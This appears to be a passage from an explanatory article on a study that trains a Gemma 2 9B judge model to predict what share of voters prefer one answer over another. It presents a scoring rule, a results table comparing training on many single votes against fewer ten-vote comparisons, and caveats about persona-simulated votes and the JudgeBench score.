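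For the single votes, the judge states a probability p that the voter chose A and receives a reward of 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the voter chose A and 0 otherwise. If 60 percent of people prefer A, a judge that always answers 1 averages a reward of 0.60, while one that answers 0.6 averages 0.76, the highest possible. A judge can therefore learn the population share from individual votes, even though it never sees two votes on the same comparison.

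| Gemma 2 9B judge | Squared error in the predicted share | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Original, probability from its A-or-B choice | 0.116 | 80.7% |
| Original, confidence rescaled by one fitted number | 0.084 | 80.7% |
| Trained on 5,000 comparisons with ten votes each | 0.097 | 83.1% |
| Trained on 50,000 comparisons with one vote each | 0.076 | 87.1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that a developer should spend a fixed budget on more comparisons instead of more votes per comparison. Their result supports this, but the two versions also used different training methods, so the number of comparisons may not explain the whole difference. Rescaling the original judge's confidence was more accurate than training on the ten-vote shares. Even the best squared error, 0.076, corresponds to a typical error of about 28 percentage points. Having only ten votes per test comparison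 can explain only a small part of that error.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing randomly chosen personas, supplied every vote in this training data and in the main test. The judges therefore learned how Gemini's answers varied between personas, which may be quite different from how people's preferences vary. On PandaLM, a separate dataset with human judgements, the trained Gemma model agreed with people 73.2 percent of the time, more often than GPT-4 did.

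A judge that predicts votes well still needs a separate test of whether it recognises correct answers. On JudgeBench, the trained Gemma model scored 46.6 percent, about the same as Gemini 1.5 Pro. Li and colleagues present this as evidence that learning to predict vote shares did not harm the model's performance on questions with right answers. The score is still too low for a developer to rely on the model to check facts such as a child's medicine dose.
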